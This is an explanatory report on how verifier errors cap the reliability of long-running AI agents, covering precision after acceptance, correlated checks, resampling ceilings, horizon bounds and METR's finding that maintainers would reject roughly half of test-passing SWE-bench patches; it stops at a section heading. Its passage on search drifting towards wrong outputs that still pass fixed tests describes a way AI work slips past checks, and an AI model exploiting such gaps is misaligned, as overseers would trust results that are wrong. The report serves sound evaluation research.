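# Quality guarantees for long-running AI agents from automated verification

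## What a quality guarantee is, and how a verifier's errors limit it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results so that it can write the next command. This loop can run for minutes or days. Suppose a company gives an agent a bug report and a code repository. After six hours of reading files, editing them and running the program, the agent hands over a change of several thousand lines. No engineer has time to read it all, so the company adopts a rule that it accepts the change into the product if every test in the test suite passes and rejects it otherwise.

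The test suite in this example is a *verifier*, any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output. Other verifiers include a second language model that judges the work, a vote among several attempts, and a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. Each checks the output against a *specification*, the written statement of what the output must do. A verifier can make a *final check* of the finished output or a *step check* after each step.

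Passing the tests does not guarantee that an agent's work is correct. To measure how often a verifier is wrong, someone has to compare its verdicts with *ground truth*, a judgment of correctness that is treated as right, such as a maintainer's careful review. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, cites one such comparison for coding agents, in which nearly 30% of the patches that passed the tests behaved differently from the human-written fix. These differences are not necessarily defects, but they show how much behaviour the tests leave unchecked.

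### Proofs, bounds and averages

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a proof that one particular output, such as a program, meets its specification on every possible input. If the proof checker is sound, the only remaining risk is that the specification may not match what its writer meant.

A bound on the error rate covers many outputs together and gives no assurance about any single one. For example, it might state that at most 5% of the outputs a procedure accepts are wrong. The bound holds with a stated probability and under stated assumptions, usually that future tasks resemble the ones used to set the procedure up. A rigorous bound can also limit a different error from the one the user is worried about. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a method that monitors an agent's run and raises an alarm when the run looks likely to fail, with a guaranteed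 limit on how often it flags a successful run. That limit does not cover how many failing runs the method misses.

The weakest claim is a measured average with no bound, such as "92% of the accepted outputs on these 500 tasks were correct." Most published figures on AI agents are of this type, and they describe only the tasks that were measured. The company in the example doesn't have even a measured average, because its rule has no known error rate until somebody compares merged changes with ground truth.

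### Two errors, and two ways of naming them

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A *false negative* is a correct output that the verifier rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A false-positive rate of 10% means that the verifier accepts one in ten wrong outputs, not that one in ten accepted outputs is wrong.

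Many papers count finding an error as the positive result, as a medical test does with a disease, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted research in economic theory, false positives are the checking model's objections to sound mathematics, and the "more dangerous" false negatives are errors it misses. The false alarms in *E-valuator* and in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an enterprise agent, are false negatives in the sense used here. The latter paper pairs the false-alarm rate with a "catch rate", the share of true errors that a check flags. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

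### Precision after acceptance

Users want to know the *precision after acceptance*, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It depends on these error rates and on the *base success rate*, the probability that the agent's output is correct before any check.

An agent produces 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, and a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 450 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of accepted outputs are correct, which is its precision. If the agent then works on harder tasks and succeeds on only 10% of them, the same verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct outputs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 50%.

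The general rule is simplest in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. Write p for the base success rate. An output is correct and accepted with probability p × (1 − false-negative rate), and it is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × false-positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − false-negative rate) / false-positive rate

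*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this from Bayes' rule and shows that one check multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, whatever produced the candidate. With both error rates at 10%, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1. These are the two results above. The table gives precision for other cases, all with a 10% false-negative rate.

| Base success rate | False-positive rate 10% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
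|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A buyer can use the same formula to work out how accurate a verifier must be to reach a target precision. Precision of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that an accepted result is correct. If the agent's base success rate is 50%, the verifier's true-positive rate must be at least 99 times its false-positive rate. With a false-negative rate of 10%, the false-positive rate can then be no more than 0.9/99, or about 0.9%. If the base success rate is 10%, the limit falls to about 0.1%, so a weaker agent needs a stricter verifier.

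For a given verifier, agent and kind of task, the formula gives a *confidence ceiling*, the highest precision after acceptance that the verifier can support, no matter how much computing is used. Repeated attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the success rate converges to this ceiling as attempts increase.

### What false negatives cost

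False positives and false negatives do not affect precision equally. In the earlier example, with a 50% base rate and 10% error rates, eliminating false negatives raises the ratio from 9 to 10 and precision from 90% to 90.9%. Halving false positives instead raises the ratio to 18 and precision to 94.7%.

False negatives mainly increase the number of attempts and reduce *coverage*, the share of tasks for which the verifier accepts some output. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, writes that "rejected correct answers cost throughput, not precision". The verifier that reaches 99% precision from a 50% base accepts about 45% of outputs, so an agent that retries after each rejection needs 2.2 attempts on average. If the verifier's false-negative rate rises from 10% to 50%, precision falls only to 98.2%, but the average rises to 3.9 attempts. If the company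 allows three attempts per task, coverage drops from 84% to 59%. These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard.

That holds well for one check with a low false-positive rate, but less well for a verifier that always rejects the same kind of correct answer, such as valid code in an unusual style. If the agent's only good solutions to a task have that style, more attempts will not help. Han finds that such rejections can also ruin precision when an output must pass many checks in a row. In one calculated example, a check accepts 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check raises precision. But precision eventually falls towards zero as checks accumulate, because they eliminate the correct outputs before the most deceptive wrong ones.

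### When a second check adds little

If one check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 9, a second such check multiplies them by 9 again only if its mistakes are independent of the first's once we know whether the output is correct. *Correlated errors* tend to fall on the same items, so a second attempt or a second check adds less than it seems to.

Han calculates how large the difference can be when the base success rate is 50%, each check accepts 30% of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3.

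| Checks passed | Precision if errors are independent | Precision with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

This is a selection effect. The wrong outputs that remain after five checks are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss, so the sixth check catches a smaller share of them than the first did. If the checkers share a complete blind spot, a set of errors that none of them ever catches, adding checks eventually stops helping. If 5% of wrong outputs fall in the blind spot and half of all outputs are correct before checking, precision stays below 95.2% with any number of checks.

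These cases are computed from a simplified model, and real correlations have to be measured. They are likely to be large when a model checks its own work. Han cites a test of 14 open models in which, on average, 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after its self-check, though the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In Han's model, adding a different kind of checker (another model family, a tool, or outside evidence) helps more than adding copies of the same one.

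### Why longer tasks lower the base success rate

The length of a task, or its *horizon*, can mean the number of dependent steps, the time a skilled human would need, or the size of the product. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures steps by counting the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to finish. By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 on a website takes eight actions, even if a clumsy agent clicks fifty times. This separates the difficulty of the task from the inefficiency of the agent.

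The usual model of a long task assumes that all n steps must succeed and that each succeeds independently with probability p, so the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. To finish a 1,000-step task 90% of the time, the agent can fail at most about one step in 9,500.

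Compounding errors lower the base success rate in the odds formula as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success at each step, and the same verifier, with both error rates at 10%, checks the final product. After ten steps the base success rate is 60% and precision after acceptance is 93%. Precision falls to 83% at 20 steps, 57% at 40, and 30% at 60. These figures assume that the verifier judges a long product as accurately as a short one, which is optimistic.

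Aksu shows that without assuming step errors are independent, we can say only that the probability of success lies between one minus the sum of the step error rates and the reliability of the weakest step. For ten steps that are each 95% reliable, that range is 50% to 95%. Success is 50% if no run has more than one error, and 95% if all the errors occur in the same 5% of runs.

### Is the error rate constant?

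The formula p^n also assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found support for this in data from METR, a research organisation that times humans on software and research tasks and then measures how often AI agents complete them. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life.

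Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The horizon for 80% success should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in that data, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, within the noise. The horizon for 99% success should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute. Ord's curve fitted the 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two, but he compared the curves by eye and called the result suggestive.

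Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped his assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to rise or fall over time. The fitted risk fell for every model. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Estimates for high reliability are still very uncertain, because the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

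The risk may only appear to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. A constant risk across the mixture would imply 20% success on two-hour tasks (45% squared), but the actual figure is 36%, because the agent still completes most of the easier ones. The risk appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR-style curves of this shape are even compatible with a risk that rises within each task, and that no amount of the same kind of data can rule this out.

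Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated runs of one task. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding in two runs of a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If risk rises during a run, failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first, so succeeding in both one-hour runs is as likely as succeeding once on a task shorter than two hours. In METR's older data release, all five leading models showed this second pattern, which suggests that risk rises. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and none of ten leading models clearly showed the pattern on tasks that humans had actually been timed on. Zhao also notes that the pattern could arise because difficulty grows faster than human working time, even if risk doesn't change during a run. The evidence therefore leans against falling risk but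 doesn't establish that risk rises.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call p^n "only a baseline" and collect signs that one error makes the next more likely. In an experiment they cite, a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history. A coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap.

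Their own study traces 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the fault that caused each failure. In the larger of the two collections they used, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the failed runs, something elsewhere in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but no response fully removed the error in any run. A language model annotated the runs, and the authors report no check of its agreement with human annotators. The early onset is also weaker evidence against a constant fault rate than it seems. A constant rate high enough to cause several faults per run would put the first one early, and a run that repeats itself after a fault grows longer, so the fault falls earlier as a percentage of the run.

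A bigger problem is that p^n assumes the agent never repairs an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which an error enters an error-free run with probability 3% per step, and a run containing an error fails permanently with probability 5% per step. Without repair, about 5% of runs are error-free after 100 steps, as p^n predicts. If the agent repairs an existing error with probability 25% per step, about 60% of runs are error-free after 100 steps, even though errors enter error-free runs at the same rate.

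## Resampling until the tests pass

Repair happens within a run. If the verifier rejects the final result, the simplest response is to restart the agent from scratch until a result passes, which researchers call resampling. This is appealing because a weak model can often solve a problem in at least one of many attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, repeated samples from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote among the samples was right on only about 43%. A verifier that always recognised a correct answer would close that gap, and a cheap model could then match an expensive one by trying often enough.

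Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued against this hope in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* and introduced the idea of a confidence ceiling for resampling. Each new attempt may produce a correct output or a wrong one that passes the tests, and resampling can't change the ratio between those two probabilities on a given task.

### The experiment on short programs

The authors used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that come with unit tests. Other researchers had added many more hidden tests to both collections, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The authors used the original tests as the verifier and the stricter extended suites as ground truth, so a false positive is a program that passes the original tests and fails the extended ones. They gathered at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. After dropping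 tasks on which the test suites contradicted each other or seemed broken, they had 150 tasks from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would come back as 2. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers.

Across several model families, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests rose steadily as a model's single-attempt accuracy fell. The paper calls this share a false-positive rate, but in this report's terms it is one minus the precision after acceptance. The odds formula predicts part of this pattern, since weaker models have lower base success rates. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of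 the passing programs were correct.

A weak model can therefore never match a single attempt by a strong one if

P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct, given that it passed the tests).

Suppose a weak model solves 30% of tasks of some kind, and the tests accept all of its correct programs and 20% of its wrong ones. Resampling until the tests pass can raise its accuracy to at most 0.30/(0.30 + 0.14), or 68%. No number of samples would let it match a strong model that gets 75% right on the first attempt without a verifier. In the experiment, many weaker models were similarly unable to match the first-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

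The models are old and the exercises are a few lines long, so the measured rates are a poor guide to how a present-day agent would perform. The extended suites are finite, so some programs counted as correct may be wrong, which would make the true gap larger. On the other hand, some exercises are ambiguous about unusual inputs, and a program that raises an error on an empty list may fail the extended tests without being clearly wrong. The paper also did not check whether the models had seen the original tests in training. These limitations don't affect the inequality, which holds for any generator paired with any verifier.

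### Why more attempts lower precision

Tasks differ a great deal in difficulty, so an output accepted at the hundredth attempt is likely to be less trustworthy than one accepted at the first. If every task were equally hard, the two would be equally trustworthy, because each attempt starts afresh. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in the mathematics set 27% of the time. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* puts the figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model gives limited help, because models tend to struggle with the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems, for example, have a correlation of 0.80.

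Precision falls with resampling because the agent's success rate varies across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. The verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one. The company retries each task until an output passes or the allowed attempts run out.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks ending in a correct accepted output | Tasks ending in a wrong accepted output | Precision after acceptance |
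|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 5.8% | 88% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 10.0% | 84% |
| 5 | 58.1% | 19.0% | 75% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 27.1% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 66.0% | 34.0% | 66% |

Resampling stops once the verifier accepts an output, which happens on the first attempt for 82% of easy tasks but only 14.5% of hard ones. Later attempts therefore go mostly to hard tasks, where 95% of the agent's outputs are wrong, as are about two thirds of those the verifier accepts. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted output, so precision equals the share of tasks solved.

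In this example, resampling raises the share of tasks with a correct output from 42.5% to 66%, but the user can't tell the additional correct outputs from the additional wrong ones. The attempt number gives some indication. Outputs accepted at the first attempt are correct 88% of the time, at the second 69% and at the third 47%, and the figure falls towards 34% after that. A company that logs the attempt number can send outputs accepted late to a human reviewer.

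Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Task difficulty was strongly bimodal, with many tasks that a model nearly always solved and many that it almost never did, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong increased with the number of attempts. They described this with a two-type model like the one above. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (87% success per attempt), 42% are hard (13% success), and the tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. One rejection then lowers the probability that a task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%.

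### The best number of attempts

Whether the extra correct outputs are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong one does when accepted. A hidden bug in a throwaway script may cost less than the labour a correct script saves, while a security flaw in a payment system can cost far more. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct accepted program a value of 1, each wrong accepted program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and each task without an accepted program a value of 0. They assumed computing was free. For each number of attempts up to 200, they averaged the total over 1,000 random orderings of the stored programs.

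When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the reward for accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, so the model should not attempt the task.

The table above shows where such numbers come from. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as the odds that an output accepted on that attempt is correct exceed the cost ratio. In the example, the odds are 7.4 on the first attempt, 2.2 on the second and 0.9 on the third. If a wrong acceptance costs as much as a correct one is worth, the cost ratio is one and the company should stop after two attempts. At a ratio of four it should allow one attempt, and at a ratio of eight it should allow none.

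The finding that a low number of attempts is optimal is less general than the ceiling. For the Code Llama and Command models, precision fell only slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when wrong acceptances did little harm. The authors found no explanation for this difference, and they gave no evidence on which cost ratio applies in any real deployment.

Measuring an optimum precisely also takes many generated answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies a related procedure that returns the answer with the highest verifier score among k samples. On 185 sets of scored answers, the median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by k = 10, which also suggests that most of the gain comes early. But picking the best k from a curve requires comparing every point, so the error margin has to hold at all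 points at once. For a 100-question benchmark and 64 values of k, a standard design needs 192,000 generated answers to guarantee margins of about three points with 95% confidence. The paper's more efficient audit needed 79,133. Reshuffling one stored set of programs, as in the 2024 experiment, does not show how far the optimum would move with fresh programs or other tasks.

### Spreading attempts over many tasks

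A company with a queue of tasks can also choose the order of its attempts. It can retry each task until an attempt passes before moving to the next, or it can attempt every task once, drop those that pass and repeat with the rest. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare the two policies in *More Bang for the Buck*, using verifiers that make random errors at set rates. They used stored answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 1,319 school mathematics problems and 500 harder multiple-choice questions. They counted a problem as solved only if the verifier accepted a correct answer.

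False positives lowered the final share of problems solved under both policies. On the school problems, the share was 99.0% with a perfect verifier, 94.4% with a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 15%, and 90.3% with rates of 25% and 5%, respectively. On the harder questions, the share solved stopped rising at 63.1% with the verifier that had rates of 25% and 5%. With a perfect verifier, cycling through the questions solved 87.0% of them on a total budget of five attempts per question.

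A company that computes its ceiling from an average success rate will tend to overestimate it, because tasks vary in difficulty. The model's base success rate was 81.3% on the school problems and 46.5% on the harder questions. If all problems in a set were equally hard, the odds formula would give ceilings of 94% and 77% for the verifier that accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. The simulated ceilings are 4 and 14 points lower.

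Working in rounds reaches the same ceiling sooner. With a perfect verifier and a total budget averaging one attempt per school problem, rounds solved 81.3% of the problems, while staying on each task solved 33.6% because a few very hard problems used up the budget. At the 25% false-positive rate, the figures were closer, at 77.3% and 67.5%, because the verifier accepted wrong answers to the hardest problems and so let the second policy move on. Meir and colleagues prove that, with a large pool of tasks of varying difficulty, a first attempt at a new task is more likely to yield a correct accepted output than another attempt at a rejected one. The proof requires only that the two error rates add up to less than 1, meaning the verifier is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. In the two-type example above, a first attempt yields a correct accepted output 42.5% of the time,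 and a second attempt at a rejected task does so 18% of the time.

The simulated verifiers err at random and at the same rate on every problem. Real test suites are weaker on some tasks than others, as the HumanEval data show, and resampling on those tasks will repeatedly produce wrong solutions that pass.

### Long tasks with only a final check

Each exercise in these studies requires one short answer from the model. A long task can have such a low base success rate that the whole workload resembles the hard half of the example. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets 95% of its steps right, is paired with a verifier that checks only the finished product and never rejects a correct one.

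| Steps | Base success rate | Precision with a 1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 99% precision | Average runs per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 89% | 0.08% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 0.006% | 169 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.35% | 0.000035% | 28,500 |

At 100 steps, there are 168 wrong outputs for each correct one, so a verifier that accepts one wrong output in a hundred lets through more wrong outputs than correct ones. To reach 99% precision, it can accept only about one wrong output in 17,000. This permitted rate halves with every 13 or 14 additional steps.

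As before, the figures assume independent steps, no repair and a false-positive rate that doesn't depend on length. A long run that goes wrong early may fail in an obvious way, which would make the verifier's task easier than the table implies, but a single subtle fault in several thousand lines would make it harder. Which effect is larger can't be determined from rates measured on short programs.

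### The horizon barrier

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem. Vision-language-action models generate a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Their plans can fail by breaking a physical constraint or missing the goal. The part of the theory about long plans uses nothing specific to robots.

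In the theorem, an action counts as progress if it is physically valid and the robot can still reach the goal in the steps that remain, so a clumsy movement that the robot has time to correct is still progress. Let γ be the highest probability, over all states from which the goal is still reachable, that the model picks a progress action. A plan of T steps succeeds only if every action is a progress action, so its probability of success is at most γ^T. This limit is called the horizon barrier. Unlike the baseline p^n, it does not assume independent steps, because γ bounds the probability of progress whatever happened before. It does assume that γ stays below 1 by a fixed margin. If an agent nearly always has time to recover, γ is close to 1 and the bound is restrictive only for long plans. Grouping several movements into one action reduces the number of factors in the product, but it does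 not remove the barrier, because each longer action is harder to get right.

The second part of the theory adds a verifier. A planner proposes complete plans for at most q rounds, submits each to the verifier, outputs the first accepted plan and gives up if none passes. Write ε for the false-positive rate. Each round adds at most ε to the risk of ending with a wrong plan, so

P(output is wrong) ≤ q × ε.

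A user who tolerates a wrong output on at most 1% of tasks can stay within that limit by keeping the number of rounds times the false-positive rate below 1%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that when resampling with N attempts, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point, so false positives have little effect when the budget is small.

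The planner also has to find a valid plan before the rounds run out, and on long tasks the two demands conflict. If it draws every proposal from the same distribution, the share of valid proposals stays at γ^T or less, and Soh and Lim prove that the number of rounds it needs must then grow exponentially with T. This remains true if the share of valid proposals grows with the rounds, as long as it grows no faster than a fixed power of the round number. Even with a perfect verifier, which prevents wrong outputs, the planner still needs exponentially many rounds.

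Feedback can avoid exponential growth in the number of rounds if it multiplies the share of valid proposals from round to round. Suppose a partial check shows that the robot's first movement ends in a collision. The planner can then discard every plan that begins with that movement, instead of rejecting a single plan. If the check removes half of all invalid plans and no valid ones, and valid plans are rare, the share of valid plans roughly doubles. If the share keeps doubling, the number of rounds grows in proportion to T.

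The next table applies their formulas to γ = 0.95, with at most 1% of outputs wrong, at most 5% of tasks abandoned and no false negatives. The right-hand columns are for the case where the valid share doubles each round until every proposal is valid.

| Steps | Rounds, same proposals each time | False-positive rate allowed | Rounds, valid share doubles | False-positive rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
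| 50 | 38 | 0.026% | 5 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 505 | 0.002% | 9 | 0.11% |
| 200 | about 85,500 | 0.000012% | 16 | 0.06% |

The bound q × ε is a sufficient condition, so exceeding it doesn't prove that the planner is unreliable. At 100 steps the bound requires 0.002%, about a third of what the exact odds calculation requires, because it counts all 505 rounds even though most tasks end sooner. For plain resampling, the exact calculation can determine whether a planner that exceeds the bound is still reliable. If the verifier accepts a fixed share of wrong plans, precision tends to zero as T grows.

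The theorem on feedback needs a stronger assumption about the verifier, that it accepts any particular wrong plan with probability at most ε, whatever the planner has tried before. A fixed test suite does not meet this condition, because a wrong program that its tests don't catch will pass every time, even if the suite's average false-positive rate is low. A low average is enough when resampling from one distribution, but a search that learns from the verifier's answers changes what it proposes and can drift towards wrong outputs that pass. The pruning argument also assumes that partial checks never discard a valid plan. The theorem therefore shows how much good feedback would help, but not that the feedback available to a coding agent is good enough.

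### What raises the ceiling

A verifier without false positives has no ceiling below 100%, and Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument for this reason.

In other cases, a better generator raises the precision that resampling can reach. If the agent in the 100-step example improves from 95% to 99% per step, its base success rate rises from 0.6% to 37%. With the same verifier, which has a 1% false-positive rate, precision then rises from 37% to 98%, and 99% precision becomes possible with a false-positive rate about a hundred times higher than before. On long tasks, a modest gain in the agent's reliability per step can therefore help more than a large gain in the verifier.

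Some of this gain may be lost. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds on three coding benchmarks that the share of wrong programs that pass the tests is higher for more capable models. A likely reason is that their mistakes are subtler. This result is compatible with the 2024 finding, which concerned the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a model goes from 50% to 80% success while the false-positive rate stays at 10%, its ceiling rises from 91% to 98%. If the rate also doubles to 20%, the ceiling rises only to 95%.

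Asking the same kind of verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can raise or lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and an AI judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. It never accepts half of the wrong answers, and it accepts each of the others 60% of the time. With one call per answer, precision is 75%. With a majority over very many calls, the judge accepts every correct answer but also every wrong answer it had accepted 60% of the time, so precision drops to 67%. More calls lower precision whenever they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that real AI judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

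Adding tests can strengthen a weak test suite, as HumanEval+ shows, when the new tests cover inputs the old ones missed. Deployed agents rarely have such a suite and often have to rely on tests written by a language model. Stroebl and colleagues left open how their findings would change with such tests. *Verification Trap* (2026) gives a partial answer for coding tasks that contain a false premise. The study used model-written tests to select one of 64 candidate programs and measured how often the selected program was wrong although a correct one was available. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and reduced these errors only modestly on MBPP. The study attributes this to contamination in the verifier's evidence, which means that more tests from the same source mostly repeat the mistake.

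## Test graders compared with human maintainers

Stroebl and colleagues judged one test suite by a larger one. In a company, an engineer usually makes the final decision to accept a change, and can object to things that no test checks. The most direct comparison between tests and such reviewers comes from SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks that AI developers have widely used to report progress.

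### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from the public history of one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reported a problem (an issue), and a developer fixed it in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch.

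OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch. The first set fails on the original code and must pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and must keep passing, which shows that the patch has not broken other features. The agent sees neither set, and its patch counts as correct only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that had no major problems as SWE-bench Verified.

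The tests in this screened set still accept some patches that do not work. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all the developers' tests on the passing patches of three older agents, 7.8% failed. They estimated that about 11% of the patches were incorrect, counting the errors they found by hand among patches that behaved differently from the human fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents and cut the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

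### What the maintainers accepted

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers, rather than tests, judged AI-written patches. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 Verified issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The grader had passed 265 of them, and the other 31, which had failed, were included as a small check.

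The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could not run the project's automated checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. On that scale, the average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the SWE-bench score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly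 half of the patches that pass the tests.

The "roughly half" figure comes from these counts. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts. Subtracting the unadjusted gap leaves about 21% of attempts that the maintainers accepted, or 38% of the passing patches. Dividing that share by 0.68 raises it to about 55%.

The adjusted share is less certain than the gap itself. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so a 95% interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted share anywhere from 47% to 70%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches by mistake but never accept bad ones. If they mistakenly accepted 10% of bad patches, the adjusted share would be 47% instead of 55%.

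For each rejection, the maintainers named a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

Some rejections have no recorded reason. METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall percentages. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would once have failed the tests failed only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet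 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's own.

### Why the rejected share is not a false-positive rate

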